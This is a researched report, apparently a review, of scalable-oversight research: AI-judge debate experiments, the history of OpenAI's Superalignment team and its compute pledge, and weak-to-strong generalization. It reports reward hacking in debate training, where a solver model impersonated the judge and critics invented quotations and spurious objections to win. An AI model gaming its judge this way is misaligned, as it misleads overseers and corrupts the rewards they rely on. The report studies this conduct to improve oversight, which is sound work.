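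Over 50 training steps, the judge's accuracy on 500 new questions rose from 73.1% to 77.7%. A judge that saw no arguments stayed at about 67% despite training on the same answers, so the first judge had learned something about evaluating arguments. However, these figures average over debaters from every stage of training, so they measure the effect of training the judge rather than the debaters. Radhakrishnan found no strong link between the debaters' skill and the judge's accuracy.

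*Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) did find such a link. According to *Empirical Progress on Debate*, the AI judge in Khan and colleagues' experiments had accepted its consultant's answer about 90% of the time, which made consultancy very easy to beat. To avoid this problem, Arnesen's team trained their judge, a version of GPT-4-Turbo, on the verdicts that people had given in two earlier studies of debate and consultancy. After this training, the judge's confidence roughly matched how often it was right.

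The debater was Llama 3 8B, a small open model. It wrote alternative speeches for the same point in a debate, the judge scored the outcome of each, and the model learned to prefer the one that scored higher. Training raised the judge's accuracy by four percentage points on 433 new questions, although the training did not reward the debaters for accuracy. Consultants trained the same way became more persuasive without making the judge more accurate.

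By the end of training, debaters quoted nearly twice as many words from the story as they had at the start, while consultants quoted fewer and repeated themselves. The debaters' success with the trained judge correlated closely with their success with an untrained GPT-4o (0.98), but the correlation was weaker for consultants (0.51). This suggests that consultants had partly learned the quirks of one judge.

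The comparison conditions show where debate's advantage came from.

| What the judge saw | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| One consultant | 68% |
| One consultant for each answer, judged separately and averaged | 72% |
| Both consultants together | 75% |
| A debate | 77% |

The judge was nine points more accurate with debate than with a single consultant. Seven of those points came from seeing arguments for both answers together. The consultants who argued for the two answers never replied to each other, so refutation can account for at most the other two points. Debates with one turn, which allowed no reply, were as accurate as debates with two. Arnesen and colleagues concluded that refutation did not yet seem to affect the judge's decisions. This fits poorly with the theory of debate, in which the honest debater wins by exposing the other's mistakes.

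### Training against a judge that can be fooled

Both of these studies hid a text from the judge. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) did not do this in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, and they trained a much stronger model. In RLAIF (reinforcement learning from AI feedback), an AI judge supplies the rewards. Reward hacking is when the model learns to exploit the judge's errors instead of doing the task well.

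The task was competition mathematics. A version of Gemini 2.5 Flash learned to play both Alice, who solves a problem, and Bob, who criticises her solution. The judge, the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, then votes eight times on whether Alice's final answer is right. For example, if six votes favour Alice, she gets a reward of 0.75 and Bob gets 0.25. The standard method has no Bob, so the judge sees only Alice's solution. The researchers used the correct answers only for measurement, except in one comparison run that trained Alice on them directly.

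Under the standard method, Alice's rewards kept rising while her accuracy peaked and then fell. She began inserting text that impersonated the judge or a critic, and by 30% of the way through training she did this in about 90% of solutions. The judge's written assessments shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. With Bob present, the judge's verdicts stayed reliable for much longer and Alice's accuracy stayed near its peak.

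| Training method | Peak accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| AI judge alone | 72.6% |
| Debate | 74.7% |
| Correct answers | 77.3% |

Debate therefore closed (74.7 − 72.6) / (77.3 − 72.6), or about 45%, of the gap between the standard method and training on the answers. The two-point gain is small, and the comparison is based on three runs of the standard method, four of debate and one of training on the answers. The researchers calculated a 99.9% probability that debate's peak was higher, but they acknowledge that this figure is overconfident because the calculation treats several attempts at the same problem as independent.

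More importantly, accuracy did not decline later. A developer without correct answers can't tell when accuracy has peaked, so a method that stays accurate is safer than one that must be stopped at the right moment. This result is the best evidence so far that debate can improve training, and experiments with untrained debaters could not have produced it.

To get this result, the researchers capped criticisms at 50, 100 or 150 words. In early runs without a limit, Bob wrote longer and longer criticisms and won almost every time, because the judge was biased towards long arguments. The researchers think that players in debate training will probably learn to fool the judge unless something restrains them, and they concede that a short limit may stop Bob from explaining a subtle error.

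Wells and colleagues ran a similar experiment at about the same time, using the open model Qwen3-30B and easier mathematics problems. According to Kenton and colleagues, solutions became more accurate, but the critic learned to win with spurious objections, which made the judge less reliable. Solutions can improve even as the judge gets worse if the judge becomes too harsh but still gives better solutions somewhat higher scores. Wells's team also limited the model's private reasoning to 768 tokens (word fragments). Kenton's team think this was because the model already found the problems too easy, and used harder problems in their own experiment.

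Further tests in the 2026 Google DeepMind study were partly reassuring. When the researchers instructed Alice to give wrong answers, training for reward overrode the instruction and Alice learned to solve the problems. But training also overrode a prompt telling Bob to be honest. Early in training, Bob often admitted that a solution was correct, but later rarely did.

When the researchers weakened the judge by removing its private reasoning and limiting its response to 50 words, Bob began to invent quotations and claim that Alice had misread the question. Letting Alice reply brought her accuracy almost back to its level with the normal judge. With the normal judge, a reply had made no difference.

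Another test suggests that the judge limits how well debate works. When the researchers trained Bob on the correct answers, he learned to tell right solutions from wrong ones but was slow to learn how to convince the judge of the truth. The judge may have been too hard to persuade, or its verdicts may have been too erratic for Bob to learn from.

### When a critic helps

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* and a later post, *When does debate help a weak judge* (2026), Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal looked for conditions that would explain the mixed results. In their experiments, one model solves a problem, and a critic of the same ability decides whether to agree. A weaker judge from the same family of models then decides whether the solution is right, and its verdicts aren't used for training.

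The researchers scored judges by macro-F1, which averages how well a judge identifies right solutions and how well it identifies wrong ones. A judge that accepted every solution from a model that is right 61% of the time would be 61% accurate but have a macro-F1 of only 0.38.

| Task | Solver and judge | Solution only | Solver also defends it | Debate | Accuracy gain from debate over defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
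| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro, 3 Flash | 0.719 | 0.766 | 0.906 | 10.8 points |
| Logic | Opus 4.6, 4.5 | 0.621 | 0.615 | 0.773 | 10.9 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B, 35B | 0.661 | 0.692 | 0.833 | 7.6 |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B, 20B | 0.789 | 0.777 | 0.791 | 1.3 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | 0.729 | 0.741 | 0.739 | 0.6 |
| Maths | Qwen3.5-122B, 35B | 0.641 | 0.535 | 0.690 | 2.5 |
| Maths | gpt-oss-120B, 20B | 0.750 | 0.682 | 0.746 | 5.0 |
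| Maths | Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | 0.625 | 0.541 | 0.575 | 1.5 |

Elasky and colleagues count five successes out of eight, because debate significantly beat the solver's own defence in both logic rows, the first code row and the first two maths rows. The maths results are less impressive in light of the middle columns, which show that the judge did much worse in maths when the solver defended its work, mainly because the solver persuaded it to accept wrong solutions. With gpt-oss, debate only reversed this decline, and the judge did just as well when it saw the solution alone. In logic, and with the larger Qwen models in code, debate clearly beat both the solver's defence and the solution alone.

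Julian Michael, who led the study with university debaters, questioned the use of macro-F1 in a comment on the post. Macro-F1 favours judges who accept and reject in balanced proportions, so even random guessing could look better under debate. The researchers replied that this could explain only about one point of the 14-point gain in code, and that all five successes remained significant on a measure on which random guessing scores zero. The choice of metric still changes the size of the effect. In the first maths row, debate's advantage over defence is 15.5 points of macro-F1 but only 2.5 points of accuracy, because macro-F1 gives wrong solutions as much weight as right ones, however few are wrong.

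Michael also argued that the set-up wasn't really debate, because the critic may agree with the solver and has no incentive to win. He thought it was closer to an ordinary grader with additional steps. The researchers accepted that it wasn't adversarial, so their results support asking for a second opinion, but the experiment didn't test whether lying is harder than refuting a lie.

According to the researchers, debate helps when the critic is better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checks the critic's claims instead of just summarising them. They call this a hypothesis because they tested only a handful of pairings. The later post also gives reason to doubt that judges check these claims. On coding problems, the larger Qwen judge's recall, a measure of how many cases it labels correctly, was 0.88 when the critic was right and 0.47 when the critic was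 wrong. Some of that drop must occur because critics make mistakes on harder problems. But Elasky and colleagues suspect that judges often accepted the critic's opinion without checking it, which would offer no protection against a critic who lies.

### Whether the critic needs training

If debate helps only by giving the judge a second opinion, developers could use an ordinary model as the critic and avoid the difficulties of training two opponents together. Arcadia Alignment, a research group, tested this in 2026 with a cheaper substitute for training. For each question, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions, 50 criticisms of each solution and 20 replies to each criticism. A weaker judge scored the results, so the researchers could simulate a better-trained solver or critic by selecting the highest-scoring samples.

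On coding problems, selecting the solutions the judge rated highest lowered accuracy. Adding a critic prevented this, but selecting the most effective criticisms gave no measurable further gain. Letting the solver reply helped on coding problems and logic puzzles but hurt on formal mathematical proofs.

The finding about critics conflicts with the 2026 Google DeepMind study. In that study's preliminary runs, a critic that didn't train alongside Alice did no better than having no critic, and Kenton and colleagues concluded that training the two together is essential. The amount of pressure on the judge may explain the difference. Picking the best of ten or twenty samples puts much less pressure on the judge than a long training run, in which a model has time to discover a fixed critic's weaknesses. Arcadia Alignment similarly suggest that a trained critic may start to help only once the solver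 has learned to exploit an untrained one, but neither group has tested this properly.

Arcadia's substitute still cost about $500 per question, because each question needed about 52,500 calls to the model. The main experiments covered 28 questions, which would cost about $14,000 at that rate, and were too small to detect a modest benefit from better critics.

### What cheap verdicts bought

Studies with AI judges have taught researchers more about how debate works than studies with human judges have. Several teams using different models found that one exchange usually works as well as several, at least when the judge is reasonably capable. The evidence is also clearer now that a critic can help a judge who sees the whole problem, which the 2024 results had left in doubt. Both training projects in mathematics found that a critic without restraints learns to fool the judge.

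The size of the benefit remains uncertain, as does whether it requires an adversary. Better models and harder questions may have contributed as much to the recent successes as cheap verdicts did. These studies support the underinvestment explanation more than a simple version of the cheap-experiment argument would suggest. Verdicts from untrained models became cheap in about 2023, but the more informative experiments involve training, and a large AI company ran the one with the most capable model. Before that, Arnesen's university team had to use a model with 8 billion parameters and save memory by updating only a small part of it.

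A lack of money doesn't fully explain the inconclusive results. The 2024 study made millions of model calls and found little benefit from debate when no text was hidden from the judge, as the method explanation predicts. Nearly all the later successes are in mathematics, code and logic, where a program can mark the answer. Unreliable answer keys limited which questions Elasky and colleagues could use, and cheaper judging would not have fixed that. Nobody has shown that debate training helps on a task without an answer key.

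### From AI judges to people

Results with AI judges only partly carry over to people. Carro and colleagues found that debate helped people but mostly didn't help weaker AI models, so debate that fails with AI judges may still work with people. Success with AI judges may not carry over either. In Khan and colleagues' study, debate beat consultancy by 22 points with AI judges and by 10 with people, partly because one AI judge agreed with almost any consultant.

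AI judges and people also have different weaknesses. Alice's habit of impersonating the judge worked on Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite but would probably just puzzle a person. People get tired, and a trained debater could learn to appeal to their existing beliefs. None of the training studies described here had people judge the trained debaters, so nobody knows which of the debaters' tricks would work on people.

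People are unlikely to judge whole training runs. If a run takes 100 steps with 500 debates in each, it needs 50,000 verdicts. At the earlier estimate of £10 per human verdict, that would cost £500,000, and a study with seven runs would cost £3.5m. Kenton and colleagues argue that developers may instead use each generation of models to judge the next. Experiments with AI judges would then closely resemble the real procedure, but people would still have to decide whether to trust the first judge. Arnesen's team made a small start on this by training their judge on human verdicts. A more direct test would be to show people a few hundred debates between models trained against an AI judge, and check whether people reach the right verdict more often than they did with debates from before the training.

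## OpenAI's Superalignment team

Large AI companies are best placed to run experiments that train models on a judge's verdicts. In July 2023 OpenAI promised a fifth of its computing power to research on controlling AI systems much smarter than people. It set up a team called Superalignment to lead this research, but dissolved the team ten months later.

### A four-year plan

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and its chief scientist, and Jan Leike, its head of alignment, led the team. They announced it in OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) and argued that RLHF would stop working once models became much smarter than the people judging them. They aimed to solve the core technical problems within four years. In AXRP's *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023), a podcast interview, Leike gave the deadline as mid-2027.

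The team planned to build an AI system roughly as good as a person at alignment research, then run it on a vast scale to work out how to align its successors, so that people would not have to supervise a superintelligence directly. To train this automated researcher, Sutskever and Leike planned to use scalable oversight and to study how models generalise from supervised tasks to tasks that nobody can supervise. They would then search the model for bad behaviour and for signs of trouble in its internal workings. Finally, they would deliberately train misaligned models to test whether their methods caught them.

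How much faster research would go depends on how quickly people could check the results. Suppose AI takes over 99% of the work on a project and finishes its share almost instantly. People still do the remaining 1%, so the project takes a hundredth of the time. But if someone has to check the AI's share, and checking takes a tenth as long as doing the work, the project takes

0.01 + 0.99 × 0.1 ≈ 0.11

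of the original time. Research then goes about nine times faster instead of a hundred. If nobody can check the AI's share at all, people have to either trust it or do without it.

Scalable oversight was only one part of the programme, so the pledge covered much more than debate and amplification. Burns and colleagues, who were on the team, listed it as one of several techniques that might align the first automated researcher, along with RLHF, adversarial training and their own weak-to-strong methods.

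Sutskever and Leike wrote in a footnote that solving the problem included convincing researchers in machine learning and AI safety that the team had solved it. This standard is sensible because nobody could safely try a method on a superintelligence first. But Bowkis and colleagues later argued that experts may be systematically wrong about this kind of question, in which case the team could have convinced those researchers without solving the problem.

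Most of OpenAI's previous alignment team joined the Superalignment team, according to a tweet by Leike quoted in AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023), and others came from elsewhere in the company. The team had about 20 people that summer and expected to grow to perhaps 30 by the end of the year.

### What 20% could mean

OpenAI pledged "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". Compute is the processing power, mostly from specialised chips, that developers need to train and run AI models. Journalists differed on what the 20% was a share of. The Decoder's *OpenAI launches new team to tackle superintelligence alignment* describes it as a fifth of the compute OpenAI had secured when it made the pledge, while SiliconANGLE (2023) describes it as a fifth of what would be available over the next four years.

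The team apparently didn't know how the 20% would be calculated either. In the Fortune investigation *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, Kahn (2024) cited a source who said that OpenAI never set clear metrics for the calculation. The promise could have meant 20% every year, 5% every year, or 1% or 2% for three years and most of the total in the fourth.

As a made-up example, suppose OpenAI had 100,000 chips in the first year and doubled its stock every year, reaching 800,000 in the fourth. The table shows how many chips the pledge would provide on each reading. A chip-year is one chip running for a year.

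| Reading of the pledge | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Total chip-years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% of the 2023 stock every year | 20,000 | 20,000 | 20,000 | 20,000 | 80,000 |
| 5% of the 2023 stock every year | 5,000 | 5,000 | 5,000 | 5,000 | 20,000 |
| 1% of the 2023 stock for three years, then 17% | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 17,000 | 20,000 |
| 20% of each year's stock | 20,000 | 40,000 | 80,000 | 160,000 | 300,000 |

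Under the most generous reading, the team would receive 15 times as much in total as under the least generous ones. For the first year, the only one the team completed most of, the readings differ by a factor of 20.

The phrase "secured to date" fits the first three readings better than the last. On those readings, the pledge would become a smaller share of OpenAI's chips as the company bought more. Even a steady 20,000 chips would be only 2.5% of the total by the fourth year. "Secured" is also vague, because it might include chips OpenAI had reserved but not yet received.

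It is also unclear which teams were supposed to get the compute. OpenAI dedicated it to the problem of aligning superintelligence, and although it called the new team its chief research bet, it expected many other teams to contribute. It could therefore have counted those teams' chip use towards the total. Leike tweeted at the time that "20% of compute is not a small amount", which would be doubtful on some of these readings.

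### Ten million dollars for outsiders

In December 2023 OpenAI and Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, offered $10m to researchers outside OpenAI. OpenAI's *Superalignment Fast Grants* lists awards of $100,000 to $2m for academic laboratories, nonprofits and individuals. Graduate students could apply for a one-year fellowship worth $150,000, half as a stipend and half for compute and other research costs. Applicants didn't need experience in alignment, and OpenAI promised a decision within four weeks of the closing date.

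The new programme's budget was about three times the $3.3m that Open Philanthropy had given in grants labelled as amplification or scalable oversight. But the programme also covered interpretability (the study of models' internal workings), honesty, robustness and other subjects, so the comparison overstates its funding for scalable oversight. The budget would have covered five grants of the maximum size.

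A commenter on the forum post *OpenAI's Superalignment team has opened Fast Grants* wrote that Schmidt Futures, Eric Schmidt's philanthropic organisation, had provided at least half the funding for the Fast Grants programme, and that OpenAI publicised and ran it. If that is right, OpenAI contributed at most $5m, less than the $7.5m it later gave the Alignment Project.

### How the team ended

By the time OpenAI announced the grants, Sutskever was no longer running the team. In November 2023 he and other members of OpenAI's board voted to dismiss Sam Altman, the chief executive. The staff rebelled, Altman returned, and Sutskever left the board. He remained an employee but never came back to work, and Kahn's sources said he had no access to the team's research after November. They also said he had been the only person on the team with enough influence to win arguments about compute.

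Leopold Aschenbrenner, another prominent member of the team, had left by mid-May 2024, before its leaders did. OpenAI credits him as a contributor to both the founding announcement and the grants programme. Fortune (2024) reported that OpenAI had fired him for leaking information.

On 14 May 2024 Sutskever announced his departure, and Leike immediately posted "I resigned". Three days later Leike explained that he had long disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about priorities, and that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". He added that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute" in recent months, which made its research harder and harder. OpenAI then told the remaining staff of about 25 that it was disbanding the team and would move them elsewhere in the company.

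OpenAI described the change as a reorganisation that had begun weeks earlier and would integrate the team's work more closely with its other research teams, according to Axios' *OpenAI's long-term safety team disbands* (2024). If so, it started before Leike resigned and may have contributed to his decision. John Schulman, another co-founder, took over research on the risks of more powerful models, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Reportedly Dissolves Its Existential AI Risk Team* (2024).

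Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, thanked Leike and replied that safety work had to keep pace with each new model. Kahn interpreted their reply as a shift towards testing models under development and away from theoretical work on controlling future ones.

Google and Meta had also spread safety staff among other teams. Companies argue that this helps safety work influence development, while critics think a separate team is better at securing resources. The Superalignment team was separate, had a public promise of compute and was co-led by the chief scientist, but by most accounts it still could not get the compute it wanted.

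Rosie Campbell, who had worked on another OpenAI safety team, gave a different date for the Superalignment team's end when she testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company in 2026. The Mendocino Voice (2026) reported her as saying that she learned at the end of 2024 that the team would close. The May 2024 reports are better evidence of the date because journalists wrote them within days of the event.

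### Whether OpenAI delivered the compute

Six people familiar with the team told Kahn that OpenAI never gave it the promised compute. The team received much less through the company's ordinary budget, which executives reviewed every quarter. Researchers could ask for extra chips between reviews, but executives routinely refused the team's requests, even though its total use never came close to the promised 20%.

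Five of the six sources said that the problem worsened after the board crisis, while the sixth said that the team had struggled from the start. Both accounts may be partly right. If shortages began before November, however, Sutskever's loss of influence can't be the whole explanation, and OpenAI had probably never budgeted for the commitment it announced.

All six sources were anonymous because they feared losing their jobs or their shares in OpenAI. Under the company's exit agreements, former employees could lose their vested shares if they criticised it. Altman said that he hadn't known about this provision and that OpenAI had never used it. The provision is a good reason for anonymity, but anonymity makes the sources harder to assess. Leike's public statement supports their account of a shortage, although he wrote only that the team had "sometimes" struggled, and did not say how much of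 the 20% it had received.

OpenAI, Bob McGrew and Mira Murati did not answer Kahn's questions. McGrew was the executive who told the team about the refusals, and Murati, the chief technology officer, took part in the decisions. The reasons for the refusals are unknown, so OpenAI's leaders may have needed the chips for products, or thought that the proposed experiments didn't justify using them.

Whether OpenAI broke its promise depends on how the promise is interpreted. If the team was supposed to get 20% of the 2023 compute stock in its first year, OpenAI clearly failed. If it was supposed to get a steady 5% a year, the outcome is harder to judge, because the sources gave no exact figure for what the team received. If most of the compute was due in the fourth year, OpenAI could not have missed the target before 2027, and it could still have met it through other teams. Researchers would have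 found such a pledge hard to plan around, because nobody could check it until the final year.

### Where the researchers went

Within weeks of resigning, Leike joined Anthropic, a competitor of OpenAI, and said his new team would work on scalable oversight, weak-to-strong generalization and automated alignment research. Longterm Wiki describes him as Anthropic's head of alignment.

Sutskever founded Safe Superintelligence in June 2024 with Daniel Levy, a colleague from OpenAI, and Daniel Gross, who had worked on AI at Apple. Fortune (2024) reported that they described building safe superintelligence as the company's only aim. In a deposition for Musk's lawsuit in October 2025, Sutskever said he had left OpenAI because he had "a big new vision" that seemed better suited to a new company. By then, according to Calcalist, Safe Superintelligence had raised more than $3bn, about 300 times the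 value of the Superalignment grants programme.

More people left OpenAI that summer. In *Exodus at OpenAI*, Goldman (2024) named eight of them in August, including Collin Burns, first author of the weak-to-strong paper; Jeffrey Wu, who had led the work on summarising books; and Schulman, who had taken over the long-term research only three months earlier.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who had resigned in April, estimated that about 16 of some 30 people who had been working on the safety of future, more general AI systems were still at OpenAI. His count included people who had never belonged to the Superalignment team. He thought people were giving up individually rather than leaving together. Some former members of the team had moved to other groups at OpenAI where they could work on similar projects.

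OpenAI told Goldman that it was proud of its safety record and believed in its scientific approach to risk. But a company that loses half of its specialists can lose more than half of a research programme, because those who leave may be the ones who know how the experiments work. The researchers listed first on two important OpenAI studies of supervision had left by then.

### Four papers and few human judges

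At least four papers came out of the team's work, three of them after the team had closed. In December 2023 Burns and colleagues published their weak-to-strong experiments, in which small models stood in for human supervisors. The paper on CriticGPT, the model that reviews code, followed in June 2024. That month Leo Gao and colleagues also published a method for separating GPT-4's internal activity into 16 million patterns, some of which people can interpret. In July Jan Hendrik Kirchner and colleagues published a paper on training a model to write its solutions to school maths problems so that weaker models, and people working under a time limit, could check them more easily.

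Grant recipients had little time to produce anything before the team closed. Applications were open until February 2024, so even recipients who heard back within four weeks would have had only about two months with the team still in place, and any papers they published came after it had closed.

A program could do most of the scoring in three of the four projects. Burns and colleagues used questions with known answers, Gao and colleagues could measure how accurately their patterns reproduced the model's activity, and the project on school maths problems had answer keys. CriticGPT relied much more on human contractors for scoring. None of the four was a large study of non-experts supervising a model on hard questions, and none tested debate with human judges.

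A shortage of chips doesn't explain this gap, because a large experiment with online judges would need very little compute. It would cost about £30,000 by the earlier estimate. If anything, a team that couldn't get chips had more reason to run such an experiment.

The researchers' preferences probably had more influence. In the founding announcement, Sutskever and Leike called superintelligence alignment "fundamentally a machine learning problem" and invited machine-learning experts from other fields to join. They said OpenAI was consulting interdisciplinary experts on related social questions, but they did not make people's ability to judge arguments a central part of the programme. Four years earlier, Irving and Askell, also at OpenAI, had argued that alignment needed social scientists to study that ability.

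Sutskever and Leike were optimistic partly because they had "increasingly useful metrics for progress" and could study many of the problems with existing models. The desire for quick, reliable measurements also tends to lead researchers to choose a small model as the supervisor and a question with a known answer. They can then rerun the experiment whenever they change the method, without recruiting anyone. A four-year deadline makes this even more attractive.

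Limited resources probably held back human studies of whether a critic's help leads to better-trained models. The researchers who built CriticGPT considered such a test too expensive. Few universities could attempt it, but 20% of OpenAI's compute might have made it possible.

### What an undelivered pledge can show

The team never received the compute, so it is unclear what it would have achieved with it. One of Kahn's sources said the shortage held back the team's more ambitious ideas, but those ideas might have failed anyway. The underinvestment and method explanations both predict few breakthroughs from a team that lacked resources and lasted ten of its planned 48 months, so its small output does little to favour either.

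The episode shows how insecure the team's resources were. OpenAI announced a four-year commitment but allocated chips every quarter, and the team's access seems to have depended heavily on one person's standing with the chief executive. Foundation money can run out too, but a foundation that has already paid a two-year grant can't redirect it to a product after three months. Ought had far less money, $1m over two years, but could plan to spend all of it.

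A record of investment should count what a team received rather than what it was promised. Evidence from inside the team suggests that it did not receive all the resources it was pledged, so scalable oversight was never tested at that level of funding. Counting the pledge at face value would make the research look well funded in 2023 and 2024, and its unclear results would then look like a strong argument against the methods.

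Salib (2024), a law professor, drew a much broader conclusion about OpenAI in *OpenAI No Longer Takes Safety Seriously*. He argued that Sutskever and Leike could easily have moved to prestigious work on making models more capable if their safety research had become obsolete. They also believed that AI was dangerous, and OpenAI was arguably the best place in the world to reduce the danger. He concluded that they would have left only if the company had clearly stopped supporting safety.

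This argument is stronger for Leike, who gave that reason himself, than for Sutskever, who later gave a different reason. Leike also gave up less by leaving than Salib assumed, since he could continue the same research at Anthropic.

Salib accepted that people at OpenAI might have changed their minds about how dangerous AI was, but thought that closing the team after ten months would still have been irresponsible. He did not discuss the possibility that executives took the danger seriously but expected little from this particular research. Altman and Brockman's emphasis on testing current models is compatible with that view. If the executives involved held it, the refusals would be weak evidence for the method explanation, but none of them has publicly given it as a reason.

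### OpenAI's work since 2024

OpenAI has continued to work on alignment without a Superalignment team. In September 2024 it created a mission alignment team, whose job was to promote OpenAI's stated mission of making advanced AI benefit everyone, according to Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*. This team did not directly replace the Superalignment team. OpenAI disbanded it in early 2026 and moved its seven employees to other teams.

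OpenAI's job advertisements describe research closer to the old programme. *Researcher, Alignment Science* describes a team that trains models to do what users want, verify what they have done and report their limitations honestly. One of the team's projects concerns "confessions", in which a model reports its own misbehaviour. A reliable confession would save a supervisor from having to find the fault, but if the model stays silent, there is no opponent to point out the fault, as there is in debate. A 2026 OpenAI advertisement for a researcher in alignment oversight lists scalable oversight among several suitable kinds of experience.

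When OpenAI announced its contribution to the Alignment Project in 2026, it wrote that much of its internal alignment work went into methods that would keep pace with more capable models. It also argued that AI companies are well placed to do research that needs advanced models and a lot of compute, and that independent researchers can explore other ideas. The Superalignment team had been meant to do the first kind of research, but its experience suggests that working inside a company does not guarantee a team access to the company's compute.

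According to Altman, OpenAI shifted a lot of compute in August 2026 to alignment research and to new systems for monitoring its models. The scale of the shift recalls the original pledge. Altman told the journalist Alex Heath, whom the newsletter thezvi quotes, that unreleased models were showing "various degrees of misalignment". OpenAI paused training of its Astra model for two weeks and kept a larger run on hold while it installed new safeguards.

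The monitoring adds about 20% to OpenAI's compute costs, according to *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* (Constantin, 2026). If that means 20 units of monitoring for every 100 units of other work, monitoring takes up a sixth of the total. The resemblance to the 2023 figure is a coincidence. That pledge was for research into better methods of supervision, not for running the ones OpenAI already has. Altman did not say how much of the shifted compute went to research.

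The timing fits Irving's point that companies spend more readily on problems they can see. In 2023 the Superalignment team was asking for chips to prevent failures in models that did not yet exist. By August 2026 OpenAI's existing models were misbehaving, and the company accepted the cost and the delay.

Outsiders now have a larger part in checking OpenAI's work. Paul Christiano, who co-wrote the original papers on debate and amplification, has joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation and its Safety and Security Committee. This gives him some authority over the company's safety decisions, although board members don't run experiments.

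In November 2026 OpenAI announced that four outside organisations, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, would assess its models from inside the company. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes rules on publication, conflicts of interest and settling disputes. The assessors will examine the models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring systems. That list does not include how much compute OpenAI gives its alignment researchers, the main point in dispute in 2024.

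## Weak-to-strong experiments

OpenAI's Superalignment team published its weak-to-strong experiments in December 2023. The experiments need no human judges and produce a single numerical score. Anyone with two language models and a set of questions can run one, and other groups soon did. By 2026, AI agents were doing this research, and they came close to the maximum score in five days. The score measures how well a small model can supervise a larger one, but how far it applies to people supervising a superhuman system is much less certain.

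### How the experiment works

Suppose the task is to decide whether an answer to a science question is right. Burns and colleagues start with a small and a large pretrained model, which have learned to predict text from a huge collection of writing but have not been trained for any particular task. The experiment has three steps.

1. The researchers train the small model on questions with correct labels. This model, the weak supervisor, then labels a new set of questions and gets many of them wrong.
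2. They train the large model on the supervisor's labels, mistakes included. This model is the strong student.
3. They train another copy of the large model on correct labels. Its score, the strong ceiling, shows what the student could have achieved with perfect supervision.

All three models take the same test, and the researchers calculate the performance gap recovered (PGR):

PGR = (weak-to-strong − weak) / (strong ceiling − weak),

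where "weak-to-strong" is the student's score. If the supervisor scores 60%, the student 72% and the ceiling 80%, then

PGR = (72 − 60) / (80 − 60) = 0.6.

On a test of 1,000 questions, the supervisor would make 400 mistakes, the student 280 and the ceiling model 200. A PGR of 0 means the student did no better than its supervisor, and 1 means it did as well as if all its labels had been correct.

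It is odd that the student outperforms its supervisor, since it is trained to agree with the supervisor's labels. Burns and colleagues suggest that the student, a large model, already has the relevant ability from pretraining, so the labels only have to indicate which ability the researchers want, and even poor labels can do that. *Weak-To-Strong Generalization*, a 2025 forum post with the same title, compares this to learning from a textbook full of typos. A reader who only considers grammatical sentences can't learn to predict the typos, so they learn roughly what a corrected edition would have taught.

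The comparison also suggests that the method should fail when the supervisor's mistakes are easy to learn. Random typos are hard to learn, but any capable student could copy the mistake of a supervisor who always marks long answers as correct.

### Results on three kinds of task

Burns and colleagues used pretrained models from the GPT-4 family. The largest took about ten million times as much compute to train as the smallest. Results differed greatly between tasks.

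| Task | PGR with ordinary training on weak labels | Most successful improvement |
|---|---|---|
| 22 sets of language questions | Above 0.2 even with very weak supervisors, and often above 0.5 for the largest students | A confidence term, which raised the median from about 0.25 to nearly 0.8 for the widest gap |
| Chess puzzles | Near 0 with the smallest supervisors, but above 0.4 for some narrow gaps | Training a chain of models of increasing size |
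| Predicting which chatbot answer people prefer | About 0.1, and almost never above 0.2 | Extra training on the text of the conversations, which added 0.1 to 0.2 |

The last task, reward modelling, is the closest to how developers train chatbots, because RLHF relies on a model that predicts people's ratings. The method worked worst on this task. Burns and colleagues concluded that ordinary RLHF would probably work poorly on superhuman models without further research.

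Even a perfect score on this task would be hard to interpret. The "correct" labels were the preferences of people who rated ChatGPT's answers, so a PGR of 1 would mean that the student model did as well as one trained on ordinary human ratings, which are what scalable oversight is supposed to improve on.

The confidence term was the paper's main improvement. It lets the student rely partly on its own opinion when it disagrees with its supervisor. In the simplest version, which EleutherAI sets out in its replication, the student trains towards a mixture:

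target = (1 − α) × supervisor's label + α × student's own verdict.

Suppose the supervisor gives a 30% probability that an answer is right, while the student firmly believes that it is right, which counts as 100%. With α = 0.5, the target is

0.5 × 30% + 0.5 × 100% = 65%.

The student therefore trains towards "probably right" instead of "probably wrong". This helps if the student's confident answers are usually better than its supervisor's, and hurts otherwise. Burns and colleagues found large gains on most language tasks when the gap between the models was wide, but slightly worse results for smaller students.

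In chess, the PGR fell as the student grew, so the researchers tried a different remedy. They had the small model train a slightly larger one, which trained a larger one still, and so on. With this method, accuracy kept rising with the size of the final model. In early tests, the method helped only a little on language tasks and not at all on reward modelling.

Students also picked up their supervisors' errors. When a student was much stronger than its supervisor, its true accuracy often rose and then fell within one pass through the training data. Stopping training when accuracy peaked would have raised the PGR by about 0.15 on language tasks and 0.05 on reward modelling. But, as in the 2026 debate-training study, a developer without the correct answers couldn't identify the peak.

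More encouragingly, larger students copied fewer of their supervisors' mistakes than smaller ones did, despite having more capacity to learn them.

### How the set-up differs from the real problem

Burns and colleagues listed two main ways in which their experiment may be easier than supervising a superhuman model.

The first is that superhuman models will probably be very good at predicting what people think, because they will have learned from an enormous amount of human writing. Such a model could learn to reproduce its human supervisor's answers, including the mistakes. The strong models in the experiment had no comparable practice at imitating small models, so the finding that larger students copy fewer errors may not apply when the supervisors are human. Human errors may also be of a different kind.

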